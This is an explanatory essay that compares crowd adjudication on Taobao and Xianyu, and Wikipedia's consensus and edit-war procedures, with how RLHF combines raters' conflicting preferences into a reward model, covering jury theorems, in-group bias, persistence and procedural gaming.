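# What online dispute resolution reveals about aggregating contested judgments for AI feedback

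## What crowd adjudication and AI feedback have in common

Online dispute resolution settles disagreements through an online procedure instead of a court or a face-to-face hearing. The decision may come from a website's staff, a professional arbitrator or, in crowd adjudication, many ordinary users. The practice goes back to 1999, when an American company opened iCourthouse, a site where anyone could post a dispute and anyone could act as a juror. Large marketplaces adopted it because they had so many disputes. Dimov (2017), in *Crowdsourced Online Dispute Resolution*, puts the number at eBay at about 60 million a year, and calculates that if all 15,000 of its employees settled ten a day each, they would get through only two-thirds of them. eBay launched a crowd jury in 2008, and Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace, followed in 2012.

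Companies that build AI chatbots have a related problem. They train their systems partly on people's judgments about which answers are better, and people disagree. Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness, but much of it concerns contested judgments, on which informed and sincere people differ. The companies still need a single training signal or set of rules, so they need an aggregation rule, which is a procedure that turns many individual judgments into one result.

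### Two cases, five steps

*CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates crowd adjudication with a refund dispute. A buyer on an online marketplace complained that a vacuum cleaner would not charge. The seller produced a video from before the sale in which it charged normally. The buyer produced a video from just after delivery, with the battery at 2% and an indicator light flashing. Both videos could be genuine, so the jurors had to decide which should count. They sided with the buyer, following the marketplace's conventions about defects reported on arrival.

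Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to lend money to a brother who never repaid the last loan. The chatbot could set out the considerations over several paragraphs without recommending anything, or it could advise against the loan in two sentences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists disagreements over such answers as a standard difficulty: one user wants detail that another finds verbose, and caution that suits a dangerous subject is irritating in casual conversation.

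Both disagreements go through the same five steps, starting with the choice of who judges. Seventeen volunteer jurors judged the vacuum cleaner dispute. Taobao requires jurors to have been members for a year, have a good credit history and pass an exam, according to *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, by Kwan, Yang and Zhang. For the loan question, the developer recruits raters, people who judge AI outputs for a dataset. The choice of judges can change the outcome even if nobody changes their mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing the raters with the least consistent answers reversed the majority's view of what was harmful on 18.6% of prompts.

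The second step is assigning cases. The marketplace picked its 17 jurors at random and kept them anonymous. A chatbot developer has more control over this step, because it selects the prompt and has the model generate the two answers that the rater must choose between.

Both systems then collect judgments. The marketplace's jurors voted separately and gave reasons. On Taobao, buyers have three days to supply evidence such as photographs, and the parties cannot communicate with the jurors, according to *How Taobao Is Crowdsourcing Justice in Online Shopping Disputes*, an article on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila. In AI feedback, a rater usually reads two answers and picks the better one.

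The next step is to combine the individual judgments. With 17 jurors, the side that gets at least nine votes wins. Of the 6,000 disputes that Sun and colleagues collected, 13.9% ended unanimously and 9.1% ended nine to eight, but both kinds of verdict carry the same force under this rule. Other rules are possible, such as bridging, which rewards support from people who usually disagree with one another. AI developers mostly use a statistical model, described more fully below.

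The last step is to allow or refuse appeals. A party who loses before a Taobao jury can turn to customer service, although Kwan and colleagues found that fewer than 100 of more than 600,000 cases were marked as appealed. A rater on the losing side of the loan question cannot appeal. The developer can collect new judgments and train again, but it decides whether and when to do so.

### How human feedback trains a chatbot

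The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people are predicted to prefer. It starts from a language model that already writes fluent text. For each prompt in a large collection, raters see two of the model's answers and mark the one they prefer.

The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving every answer a score. In the widely used Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives it 73%. If 60 raters in 100 prefer the blunt answer about the loan, fitting the formula to that pair puts the blunt answer's score about 0.4 above the other's. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains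 that, under idealised conditions, this fitting ranks answers exactly as the Borda rule would. That voting rule ranks an option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the other options.

In the final stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point, and the strength of that penalty affects how often the model gives the answer a minority of raters prefers. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to sum to one. Here r is the answer's score, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either answer about the loan and gives no others. With β at 1, it gives the blunt answer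 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. With β at 10, it gives the blunt answer 98% of the time and the answer that 40 in 100 raters preferred only 2% of the time.

That may be the right result if the 40 made a mistake. The usual training method implicitly makes a similar assumption, treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy readings of one shared truth. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research on language data that challenges this assumption, because raters also differ when a text is ambiguous or when they hold different values. In those cases, training the reward model settles a disagreement, and its designers have chosen a voting rule even if they don't think of it as one.

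### Three standards for a good outcome

A crowd's verdict can be accurate, fair to the parties, or accepted by the losers, and these qualities don't always occur together. Checking accuracy requires ground truth, an answer established independently of the crowd, such as the result of a technician's test of whether the vacuum cleaner charges. Fairness depends on how the procedure treats the parties, including whether both can present their evidence and whether the judges favour one side. Acceptance depends on what the losers think and do afterwards. A coin toss treats buyer and seller alike but is right only half the time. A technician's report can be correct and still leave the seller convinced that the marketplace rigged the test.

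Dimov similarly distinguishes objective procedural fairness, which means that a procedure meets some stated standard, from subjective procedural fairness, which is how fair a person perceives the procedure to be. He cites a 1984 study of small claims courts by McEwen and Maiman, who found that people were more likely to comply with settlements they considered fair. The finding supports the idea that procedure matters to losers, though people may also call a settlement fair because it suits them. Taobao's tiny number of appeals is even harder to interpret, because losers may have accepted the verdicts or may have thought a small refund was not worth appealing for.

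Win rates are no better as a test of fairness. Sellers won 62.6% of the disputes collected by Sun and colleagues, who suggest that professional sellers know the rules better and keep better evidence. If so, the win rate alone doesn't show whether the verdicts were accurate or the procedure rewarded experience with paperwork.

Ground truth is also scarcer than the field's terminology implies. Sun and colleagues call the verdict of the 17 jurors ground truth, and they report that the 14 volunteers who supplied the cases had an average "accuracy" of 80.3%. That figure measures how often a juror agreed with the final majority, not how often the majority was right about the goods. Kwan and colleagues are more cautious and state that their refund disputes have no "correct outcome" for comparison.

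Questions of value pose a further difficulty because they may have no correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes the logical, empirical and normative facts on which a correct decision can depend. Whether the brother is likely to repay is an empirical question. What siblings owe one another and how firmly a chatbot should steer a stranger's family life are normative questions, and philosophers dispute whether such questions have correct answers. Even someone who believes that societies construct their moral standards, and not in timeless moral truths, can call an answer correct, provided that the society settled the standard before the vote. An answer that is correct only because the crowd chose it cannot be used to check the crowd's judgment.

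Some disagreement comes from unclear instructions. "Which answer is better?" could mean better for the person asking, for the brother or for most users, and clearer instructions would remove some disagreement without settling any philosophical question. It is often hard to tell from the data whether annotators hold different values or understood the task differently. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) argues that averaging presents a value-laden judgment as fact, based on one hate-speech dataset with three annotators per post. With so few annotators, a two-to-one split could reflect a real difference over what counts as hateful, or one person misreading the post. The paper presents its extension of the argument to reward models as a hypothesis.

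### What a larger jury adds

Where a correct answer does exist, the classic argument for trusting a crowd is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It applies when a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that every juror has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that each juror is right or wrong independently of the others. The probability of a correct majority then rises with the size of the (odd-numbered) jury and approaches certainty as the jury grows without limit.

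If three jurors decide a case by majority vote and each is independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single juror. The table extends the calculation to 13 and 31 jurors, the largest panels possible under two voting rules that Taobao has used. Its last column drops the assumption of independence.

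| Jurors | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Independent, each right 40% of the time | Same misleading clue, each right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 62% |
| 13 | 77% | 23% | 62% |
| 31 | 87% | 13% | 62% |

The middle column is the theorem in reverse. When jurors are more often wrong than right, adding jurors makes an error more certain.

The last column assumes that every dispute includes one striking piece of evidence, such as a video. It points to the right party in five disputes out of eight and to the wrong one in the other three, and each juror follows it nine times out of ten. A single juror is then right 60% of the time (0.9 × 5/8 + 0.1 × 3/8), just as in the first column. But when the video misleads one juror, it misleads nearly all of them, so too few jurors are left to outvote the error. The majority can't be right more often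 than the video, which is right in 62.5% of disputes, and a panel of 13 practically reaches that limit.

Secret ballots stop jurors from copying one another, but jurors who never communicate still share evidence, concepts and habits of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a group cannot overcome misleading facts that all its members share. Raters also share habits, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists biases toward longer answers and toward fluent but wrong ones among the common sources of error in preference data. If most raters share these biases, hiring more raters gives a more precise measurement of the biases. Open votes add the risk of cascades, in which the first few opinions sway later jurors, who stop relying on their own judgment. *Towards Crowdsourced Online Dispute Resolution* (Van den Herik and Dimov, 2012) describes sites on which jurors saw earlier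 responses before giving their own.

All of this assumes that a correct option exists. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption of such theorems. For the part of the loan question that is purely about values, the percentages in the table may have no meaning. A larger group of raters then has to be justified on other grounds, such as fair representation of the people who will use the chatbot.

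### Persistence, coalitions and procedural gaming

Shared bias needs no bad faith and no effort. Three other failures depend on what participants do within the procedure.

Persistence here means winning by taking part longer or more often than others, whatever the merits. In Kwan and colleagues' data from Taobao, the most active tenth of jurors cast more than 90% of the votes, so a small group could have a large influence even though each juror has one vote per case. The same can happen with reward models, because the standard training formula counts every comparison equally. A rater who completes ten times as many comparisons as another has ten times the weight.

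A coalition is a group of participants who act together to sway outcomes, as when a seller's friends all register as jurors and look for that seller's cases. Taobao sends out cases in random batches to make such coordination difficult.

Procedural gaming means using a procedure's rules to obtain a result that the procedure's purpose does not support. Van den Herik and Dimov give the simple example of open polling sites that let one person register, and therefore vote, several times.

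### Where the two settings differ

The shared steps make the comparison possible, but lessons from refund disputes do not transfer to AI feedback automatically. The main differences are these:

| | Refund dispute | Feedback on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Two parties gain or lose money | The rater usually gains or loses nothing from the verdict |
| Argument | Each party presents its side | The rater sees two texts, and nobody speaks for either |
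| Judges | Users of the same marketplace, often volunteers | Often paid strangers to the eventual users |
| Remedy | Appeal, where the platform allows it | New judgments and another round of training, if the developer wants them |
| Reach | One transaction | Answers, prompts and people that the feedback never covered |

Some of these differences favour AI feedback. A rater with nothing at stake has little reason to form a coalition or register twice. But such a rater also has little reason to study a hard case for long, and no aggrieved party will point out a mistake.

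The difference with the largest consequences is how widely the judgments are applied. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model must generalise from the answers raters saw to new answers, from selected prompts to new prompts, and from the raters to a much wider population. Training then favours answers that score well, which may be unlike any the raters compared. If a jury believes a doctored video, one seller has to pay a refund, but if raters reward confident errors, the reward model can favour such errors in conversations on subjects that none of the raters judged.

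## Taobao's juries of buyers and sellers

eBay gave its user jury little to decide. The community court, which ran in India until 2011, heard only sellers' complaints about unfair reviews. If 11 of 21 randomly chosen jurors agreed with the seller, eBay removed the review. Lin (2025), in *Self-Regulatory ODR in China's e-Commerce Market*, traces the court's failure largely to recruitment. Jurors served by invitation and had to meet strict conditions, so some complaints failed simply because too few people voted.

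Alibaba let any qualified Taobao user volunteer, and it gave jurors a wider range of cases, including refunds, abusive reviews and sellers' appeals against penalties. Liu's *You Be the Judge* cites a former employee who designed the system. The employee said that some disputes were too complex for the company to resolve alone and that it hoped involving users would make the process fairer. Caseload was not the main motive, according to the employee. Taobao also put policy questions to panels of 800 to 1,000 jurors. One panel voted to remove from the site a legally registered Chinese brand of baby bottles whose name resembled that of a well-known Japanese brand. The jurors had to decide how far a marketplace should go in protecting customers from confusion, which no test of the bottles could have settled.

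### How a refund dispute reached a verdict

When a seller refused a refund request, the buyer could take the dispute to the platform and choose between customer service and the jury. Jurors trained and took an exam for each category of case. The one-year membership rule stopped sellers from opening new accounts to vote in their own favor.

Taobao's system formed random batches once enough disputes of one type had accumulated. It sent each batch to a random subset of jurors and shuffled the order for each juror. Jurors saw one case at a time, without the parties' names or addresses. They could skip a case, but Taobao monitored skipping and could suspend anyone who did it repeatedly, which made it harder to hunt for a friend's dispute.

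Each juror voted alone and learned the result at the next login after the case had closed. The first side to reach a fixed number of votes won. From August 2016 to December 2017 that number was seven, so a case needed 7 to 13 votes. In the two months before and the two months after that period, it was 16, so a case needed 16 to 31. If the buyer won, Taobao enforced the verdict by freezing the payment or taking money from the seller's deposit.

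Jurors earned ten experience points per refund dispute, whichever side they backed, and rose through eight ranks as they gained points. They therefore gained nothing by guessing how others would vote. But a juror who skimmed the evidence earned as much as one who studied it, so the scheme rewarded speed. Half of all cases closed within 73 minutes of submission, whereas customer service usually took three to four days.

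### Comparing jurors on the same case

Kwan and colleagues obtained data from Alibaba on all 618,329 refund disputes that the jury decided between June 2016 and February 2018. In those cases, 155,520 jurors cast 6.2 million votes. About 80% of the jurors were buyers, and sellers complained that they favoured other buyers. Sellers received only 41% of the votes in an average case, but they may simply have been in the wrong more often.

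To get around this problem, the researchers compared buyers and sellers who had judged the same dispute. Their regression gave each case its own baseline (a fixed effect) to account for the strength of the evidence and anything else common to all of its jurors. It also adjusted for each juror's age, gender, province and experience. Seller jurors were 4.07 percentage points more likely than buyer jurors to vote for the seller, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.9 to 6.2 points, calculated from the standard error. Sellers received about 40% of all votes, so the difference is about 10% in relative terms.

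Selective skipping could distort this comparison. Taobao kept no record of skipped cases, so the researchers looked for indirect signs of skipping by grouping cases by their first five votes and checking who voted next. Sellers made up 15% to 16% of the next two jurors whether the early votes favoured the buyer or the seller. If sellers had been seeking out cases their side could win, their share should have been higher in those cases.

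The paper calls the gap in-group bias, a tendency to favour the party from one's own group. At least part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. For example, sellers may know more about how parcels get damaged or how often buyers invent faults, and buyers may know more about misleading listings.

### Close cases, perceived threats and experience

The gap was wider in ambiguous cases. The researchers used the first three votes to classify each case and the next four to measure the gap, so that no vote was used for both. The gap was 3.3 points when the first three jurors agreed and about 4.5 points when they split two to one. Bias could explain this, because sympathy can influence jurors more when the evidence is unclear, but so could a difference in expertise, which matters most in the same cases.

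The finding on perceived threats is harder to explain by expertise. When jurors logged back in, Taobao showed them the outcomes of the cases they had judged on their last active day, next to their own votes. Suppose a buyer judged ten cases and sided with the seller in four, while the majority sided with the seller in six. The buyer might conclude that buyers were losing cases they deserved to win. Jurors on both sides reacted to such discrepancies by voting more for their own group. A 20-point discrepancy, about one standard deviation, widened the voting gap between buyers and sellers by about six points, more than the average gap itself.

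Taobao's feedback seems to have hardened jurors' leanings rather than prompting jurors to question them. An AI developer who shows raters how the majority voted shouldn't assume that the minority will adopt the majority's view. The hardening effect may be weaker among raters who have no group interest to defend, although many will have one on political or religious questions.

Experience had the largest association with the gap. Among jurors with no experience, sellers were 23 percentage points more likely than buyers to back the seller. At the median level of experience, the gap was only 1.3 percentage points. But that median is taken over votes, and prolific jurors cast most of them. The juror behind the median vote had judged more than 10,000 cases of all kinds, while the median juror had judged three refund disputes in the data and had about 140 experience points. The study's formula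 puts the gap at about 14 percentage points for jurors with that much experience, so the typical juror was far more partial than the 1.3-point gap suggests.

Part of the decline could be due to biased jurors quitting. Kwan and colleagues therefore followed the same jurors over time and found that, in the full sample, jurors became less biased as they gained points. But the evidence for learning is less consistent than the contrast between veterans and novices. During the seven-vote period, the decline was statistically significant only among jurors active on at least 25 days. When the researchers counted only refund disputes as experience, the decline across all jurors was small and not statistically significant.

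The most active 1% of jurors, about 1,550 people, cast more than 70% of the votes. These jurors were also the least partial between buyers and sellers, but any other habit they shared would have affected a very large number of verdicts.

### From partial votes to changed verdicts

A biased vote changes a verdict only if the case is close. Suppose the first side to reach seven votes wins, and each juror is equally likely to back either side. If each juror's chance of backing the seller rises by 1.3 percentage points, the seller's chance of winning rises from 50% to nearly 54%. If each juror already has an 80% chance of backing the seller, the seller's chance of winning is already above 99%, and the same shift raises it by only about 0.2 points.

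To estimate the total effect, Kwan and colleagues simulated 500 days of the jury's work. They began with 35,308 jurors, added 190 a day and released 1,000 cases a day in batches of 50. As in the real data, experienced jurors responded faster, took on more cases and were less likely to leave. The researchers drew the balance of each case from the actual disputes and generated the votes from their estimated effects of experience and of buyer or seller status.

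Nobody knows whether buyers or sellers were impartial, so the researchers tried both extremes to define an unbiased vote. Making every juror vote like a seller, which removes the bias if sellers are impartial, changed 2.17% of outcomes. Making every juror vote like a buyer, which removes it if buyers are impartial, changed only 0.31%, because sellers cast few of the votes. Unbiased voting probably falls between these extremes, with the two biases partly cancelling out.

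The paper rounds the larger figure, 2.17%, to "no more than 2%". That share of the real caseload would be about 13,400 disputes. The figure rose to 3.12% when the researchers made more of the cases ambiguous. The simulated votes also left out the separate effects of ambiguity and perceived threat, which both widened the gap, so the true share could be somewhat higher, though probably still small.

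### Larger panels and better routing

The researchers used the same simulation to compare ways of reducing the bias. The table gives the share of outcomes that bias changed under each policy.

| Policy | Votes per case | If only buyers are biased | If only sellers are biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to 7 votes | 8 | 2.17% | 0.31% |
| First to 16 votes | 19 | 1.79% | 0.30% |
| Twice as many new jurors | 8 | 2.54% | 0.36% |
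| Novices cast the first five votes | 8 | 3.35% | 0.34% |
| Close cases go to veterans | 8 | 1.28% | 0.09% |
| Close cases go to veterans, clear ones to novices | 8 | 1.31% | 0.11% |

Raising the threshold from 7 votes to 16 more than doubled the number of votes but reduced the effect of bias by only 5% to 17%. Veterans respond first and have limited time, so the extra votes came disproportionately from novices. The real data show a similar pattern. The gap between buyers and sellers was 5.2 points when Taobao required 16 votes and 3.9 points when it required 7, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among the first 7 voters in each case, the gap was almost identical in the two periods.

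Recruiting more jurors made matters slightly worse. New jurors voted eagerly on their first day and displaced experienced jurors, but most of them then left. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that the quality of jurors stays the same as the panel grows, whereas Taobao's larger panels were less experienced.

The most effective policies sent close cases to experienced jurors. In the simplest version, anyone could cast the first five votes. If those votes split three to two, as they did in about 18% of cases, only jurors at the fifth rank or above could cast the rest. This reduced the effect of bias by 41% if buyers were the biased group and by 71% if sellers were, without adding votes. A second version also reserved cases for novices when the first five votes were unanimous, as they were in about half of cases. It worked almost as well and gave novices more practice, but it increased the number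 of jurors who reached the fourth rank by less than 2%.

Taobao did not test either policy on live cases, and the simulation assumes that jurors become less biased as they gain points. If biased jurors quit instead of learning, training novices would help less, but sending close cases to veterans should still help.

AI developers could easily copy the first step by collecting a few judgments on each prompt and putting more effort into prompts where they conflict. The second step is harder to copy. Experienced raters may be better at spotting a factual error or applying a detailed instruction, but when raters disagree because their values differ, passing the question to experienced raters replaces the disagreement with the opinions of a small and unusual group.

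### Errors that all jurors share

These results can show in-group bias, but not a bias that all jurors share, even if it decided thousands of cases. The case baselines that make the comparison between buyers and sellers fair also remove everything that a case's jurors have in common. If every juror trusted doctored screenshots, for example, buyers and sellers would make the same mistake at the same rate, and the gap between them would be zero.

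Kwan and colleagues had no ground truth, so they measured how often each juror agreed with the majority of the others. Average agreement was 76%, and it rose by about eight percentage points as a juror went from no experience to the median level. They think this rise probably reflects better judging. But experienced jurors cast most of the votes, so agreeing with the majority largely means agreeing with them, whether or not they are right.

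The tiny number of recorded appeals doesn't show that the verdicts were correct either. Lin reports that Taobao's 2014 rules made valid verdicts final, but other accounts describe a way to appeal to customer service. Some losing parties may not have appealed because they believed they had no right to.

Many sellers did not accept the system. They complained, among other things, that jurors who were buyers favoured buyers, and these complaints led the Alibaba division responsible for refund disputes to send fewer of these cases to the jury. The daily average fell from 990 in December 2017 to 435 in January 2018, and in February the division stopped sending refund disputes to the jury. The later estimate that bias changed about 2% of outcomes suggests that the sellers' fear was exaggerated, but at the time they could see only that most jurors were buyers and that most verdicts went against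 sellers.

### User juries after 2018

The Taobao jury continued after this withdrawal, though its present status is unclear. Lin reports that Taobao's 2021 rules still listed disputes between buyers and sellers among the jury's cases, and that the jury had moved from the website to the mobile app. Liu describes it as widely used on the main site by 2020 and now frequently used on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. Neither account establishes that the main site still sends refund disputes to jurors in 2026.

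Xianyu's juries have 17 members. Jurors need a high enough score from Alibaba's credit-rating service, have 24 hours to vote and can see the running totals only after voting. Some losing parties complain that jurors vote hastily, without reading the evidence. This is plausible, since one juror interviewed in 重庆商报's *年轻人迷上在线“断案”* (2024), a newspaper report on young people who judge disputes online for fun, votes during the few minutes she spends waiting for the metro.

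Chinese courts have nevertheless given these verdicts some weight. Lin reports that in a 2019 case, a judge treated a Xianyu verdict as a reflection of online consumers' trading habits and attitudes, and ruled the same way. This is a narrower use of a crowd than relying on it to establish the facts. Seventeen users may be poor at detecting a faked video but still be a reasonable guide to what users expect of a second-hand seller.

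User juries were still deciding disputes in 2025. Sun and colleagues collected 6,000 of these disputes between May and December from a second-hand platform that they do not name, but its 17-member panels match Xianyu's. Sellers won most of these cases but only about 38% of those in the simulation that Kwan and colleagues built from the Taobao data. The comparison is limited because the two platforms sell different goods under different rules.

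The second-hand cases also offer some evidence on what persuades jurors. Buyers submitted an average of 5.5 pieces of evidence and sellers 2.5, yet the side that submitted more files or longer texts had no visible advantage. If that holds up, a party cannot win just by submitting more material. However, the finding comes from inspecting a plot, which could miss a weak relationship. Li, Wang and Lu (2026), in *How Does Evidence Persuade Crowd Jurors?*, study the question more formally using cases from a second-hand platform. They draw on a psychological theory that distinguishes persuasion by the substance of an argument from persuasion by superficial cues, and on research into people's tendency to favour evidence that confirms what they already believe.

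### Predicting verdicts with AI

Sun and colleagues collected the disputes to test whether AI could replace the volunteers, whose verdicts can take days. Their system simulates 17 jurors with one of Google's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each simulated juror identifies the point in dispute, searches the evidence for relevant details, compares the two sides' claims and votes. The jurors then read each other's reasons and can change their votes over up to three rounds. They also receive guidelines that another AI model drew from past verdicts.

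The system's verdict matched the human jury's in 72.9% of test cases. Sellers won 62.7% of those cases, so a program that always chose the seller would have scored only about ten percentage points lower. Of the 14 individual models tested, all since superseded, only two beat that rule, both by less than a percentage point. The human volunteers had a higher match rate, 80.3%, but they had an advantage because each volunteer's own vote counted towards the verdict. Their figure also covers a larger set of cases than the AI test.

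The individual models generally favoured buyers. Among disputes that human jurors had decided by nine votes to eight, for example, DeepSeek-V3 was 66.5 points more accurate when the buyer had won than when the seller had. The models may have learned ordinary consumer-protection norms, under which a worn item counts as defective, while the platform's users expect second-hand goods to show some wear.

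The researchers also added the system's components one at a time on a separate set of validation cases. Written rules, such as treating signs of use as normal in second-hand goods, raised the basic model's match rate from 54.2% to 58.8%. Structured reasoning about the evidence raised it to 67.3% with a single simulated juror. Using 17 jurors who discussed the case added less than three percentage points, and the guidelines from past verdicts added another 2.3. The full jury processed about 17 times as much text as the single juror.

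Like a reward model, such a system succeeds by reproducing a crowd's judgments, mistakes included.

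## How Wikipedia editors settle disputes over content

Wikipedia's volunteer editors argue in public and can often keep changing the disputed text while they argue. No fixed number of votes settles the matter, unlike on Taobao, where jurors voted alone and a fixed number of votes ended each case. Wikipedia has a single article on each subject, so editors have to settle on one version. The site's rules call for consensus, and if editors can't reach it on a proposed change, the article normally keeps its earlier wording.

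### From reverted edits to a closing statement

Yasuke was an African man who served the Japanese warlord Oda Nobunaga in the early 1580s. Judging whether he was a samurai depends partly on sparse historical records and partly on what the word meant at the time. Editors of his Wikipedia article disagreed about this before May 2024, when news came that he would be a major character in the video game *Assassin's Creed Shadows*. His status then became part of a culture war over video games, as Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee found in *Backlash to diversity and inclusion* (2024).

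Disputes over content often begin with a revert, in which one editor undoes another's change. When editors keep reverting each other, they are in an edit war. In spring 2024, one editor put the word "samurai" back into the introduction of the Yasuke article. On the article's talk page, where editors discuss it publicly, another editor objected to the sources. *Britannica* cited no primary sources, and editors had already criticised an article in *Smithsonian Magazine* as unsuitable.

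If the talk page doesn't settle a dispute, any editor can open a request for comment, which invites the wider community to join in. Zhang (2019), in *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion*, describes how it works. A bot lists the request by subject and notifies a random selection of editors who have signed up for such notices. The discussion runs for 30 days by default. An editor who took no part, known as the closer, can then write a statement summarising the arguments and announcing a result.

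On 21 May 2024, an editor opened a request for comment on Wikipedia's article about Yasuke. The question, preserved in *Requests for comment/Article topics*, was whether the article should present the view that Yasuke was a samurai, held by the author Thomas Lockley and others, as "a significant minority view" near the bottom of one section. This wording presupposed that the view was a minority one, which was part of what the editors were arguing about. The editor who closed the discussion in June found a consensus, and the article then called Yasuke a samurai without that qualification.

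The dispute continued anyway. An editor later asked for arbitration, writing in the *Preliminary statements* of Wikipedia's Yasuke arbitration case that normal consensus building had "completely broken down".

### Weighing arguments instead of counting votes

Under Wikipedia's policy on consensus, the quality of an argument matters more than how many editors share it. If nine editors say only that they prefer one wording, while four cite specialist histories that support another, the editor who closes the discussion can side with the four. But Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, which is an essay and not a binding policy, warns closers against "supervoting", which means imposing their own view while claiming to summarise the debate.

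The number of supporters still matters. In *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, Wikipedia co-founder Sanger quotes the essay's advice that numbers "play a role" but do not settle the outcome alone. He objects that the editors who close discussions pick a winning view instead of looking for a fair account of the competing ones. His objection is strongest where good sources conflict and the article could easily report both sides, and weaker for choices that leave little room for compromise, such as whether to delete an article.

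Weighing arguments and counting votes probably give the same answer in most cases. About half of the requests for comment that Zhang and colleagues collected included a poll, and most polls with two options leaned heavily one way. The closer's discretion matters most in the remaining cases. Closers are a fairly small group: over seven years, 759 people formally closed requests, and the most active account closed 352, or about one in twelve. The median closer had made about 17,600 edits to Wikipedia, compared with about 1,260 for the median participant.

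Participants can challenge a closing statement on the closer's talk page or ask administrators to review it. Two editors keep a list of such reviews, which contained 80 cases from 2011 to mid-2017. Forty percent of the reviewed results stood, and 25% changed. These figures don't show how often closers err in general, because editors mostly ask for reviews of contentious results.

The editor who closes a Wikipedia discussion can discount a preference that comes with no relevant reason, but an AI developer can't do that if its raters only mark which of two answers is better.

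### Requests that nobody closes

Jane Im, Zhang and two colleagues gathered 7,316 requests for comment that editors of the English Wikipedia opened between 2011 and 2017. They could classify the outcome of 7,087. Closers formally ended 57.65% of these. Editors ended another 9.48% informally, for instance because the answer had become obvious. The other 32.86% went stale, meaning the discussion stopped and a bot eventually removed the request's tag without anyone announcing a result.

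To find out why some requests were never closed, the researchers read 40 of them, chosen at random, and interviewed ten of the most frequent closers. In 22 of the 40, the participants' own comments pointed to a reason. In 14 of those, the reason was something the person who opened the request had done, such as asking a vague or slanted question or trying to recruit sympathetic editors. In another four, the participants bickered. In the last four, the answer was so clear that nobody needed a closer, which suggests that the share of stale requests somewhat overstates the share of unsettled disputes.

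In interviews, closers described problems that the discussions themselves did not show. Six of the ten mentioned requests too complicated to make sense of, and six said that a lack of subject expertise could keep a request open. Some avoided angry disputes because they expected the losers to pursue them afterwards. One had closed a fight between two large factions and said that people later held it against him when he sought a position on the site. Zhang told MIT News, in *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, that too few people were willing to close the long and difficult discussions.

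These problems give an advantage to whoever prefers the existing text. If a discussion becomes so long and unpleasant that nobody will close it, the proposed change usually fails by default. Im and colleagues did not test whether editors prolong arguments to block changes, but doing so would be a simple way to game the process.

The researchers also trained a model to predict which requests would go stale, using 61 features of the discussion, the participants and the page. The best version was right 75.3% of the time, a modest improvement over the 67.2% achieved by predicting that every request would be closed, formally or informally. Judging by the precision and recall Zhang reports, the model identified only about half of the requests that went stale, and about a third of the requests it flagged did not go stale. Accuracy already exceeded 70% a week after a request opened, early enough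 for someone to step in.

The size and shape of the discussion were the most useful predictors, with an accuracy of 73.3% on their own. The length and tone of the opening question did no better than the baseline, even though the most common problem in the hand-read sample was how people opened requests. Counting words and hostile terms probably can't detect a vague question.

Editors opened about two requests for comment a day in 2024, down from about three before 2021, according to Wikipedia's *Requests for comment/FAQ*. Five to 20 people typically take part in each.

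### Do stubborn editors win edit wars?

A stubborn editor could win a single dispute by wearing down opponents, or a faction could win over years by staying on the site while its rivals leave. Edit wars provide evidence only about the first kind of persistence.

Whoever makes the last revert in an edit war gets their version of the text. Chhabra, Kaur and Iyengar (2020), in *Dynamics of Edit War Sequences in Wikipedia*, found 96,734 edit wars in the histories of 1,208 controversial articles and analysed 33,142 of them in detail. The first revert still stood at the end of 58.69% of these wars. The editor who made it was slightly more likely to prevail if they had made more edits to the article, or more reverts, than the editor on the other side.

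A model that combined the editors' activity with features of the disputed text predicted the winner 66% of the time. Always picking the first editor to revert would have been right 59% of the time, so activity seems to help a little but is far from decisive.

Some of the winners were only removing vandalism. The other side had inserted swear words or other terms from a list of banned words in 11.25% of the edit wars where the first revert stood and 2.73% of those where it did not. The detailed analysis also left out wars between two editors, where one person's stubbornness might matter most.

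The longest edit war in the data concerned Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the first president of Turkey. In April 2008 an account replaced the whole article with a short attack on him, and an automated account restored the original. Others joined both sides, and the original text survived after 20 accounts made 105 reverts in two days.

### Limits on reverts and repeated comments

Wikipedia normally allows each editor at most three reverts on a page within 24 hours, with exceptions for cases such as obvious vandalism. Administrators can block editors who exceed the limit and can also act against slower edit wars that stay within it.

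This rule restrains an individual more than a group. One editor facing three opponents can make three reverts in a day, while the opponents can make nine between them. The rule therefore shifts the advantage from persistent editors to larger groups, which gives editors a reason to recruit allies, although Wikipedia also restricts recruitment.

Limits on how much an editor can comment are less exact. Editors call it "bludgeoning" when someone replies to nearly everyone who disagrees. Administrators can ban a persistent offender from a subject, and in some contentious areas they can limit how many words each person writes. One closer told Im and colleagues that other participants may stop taking such a person seriously or get tired of repeating themselves. The tactic fails if they ignore the offender, but if they leave the discussion, the closer has fewer opposing arguments to weigh.

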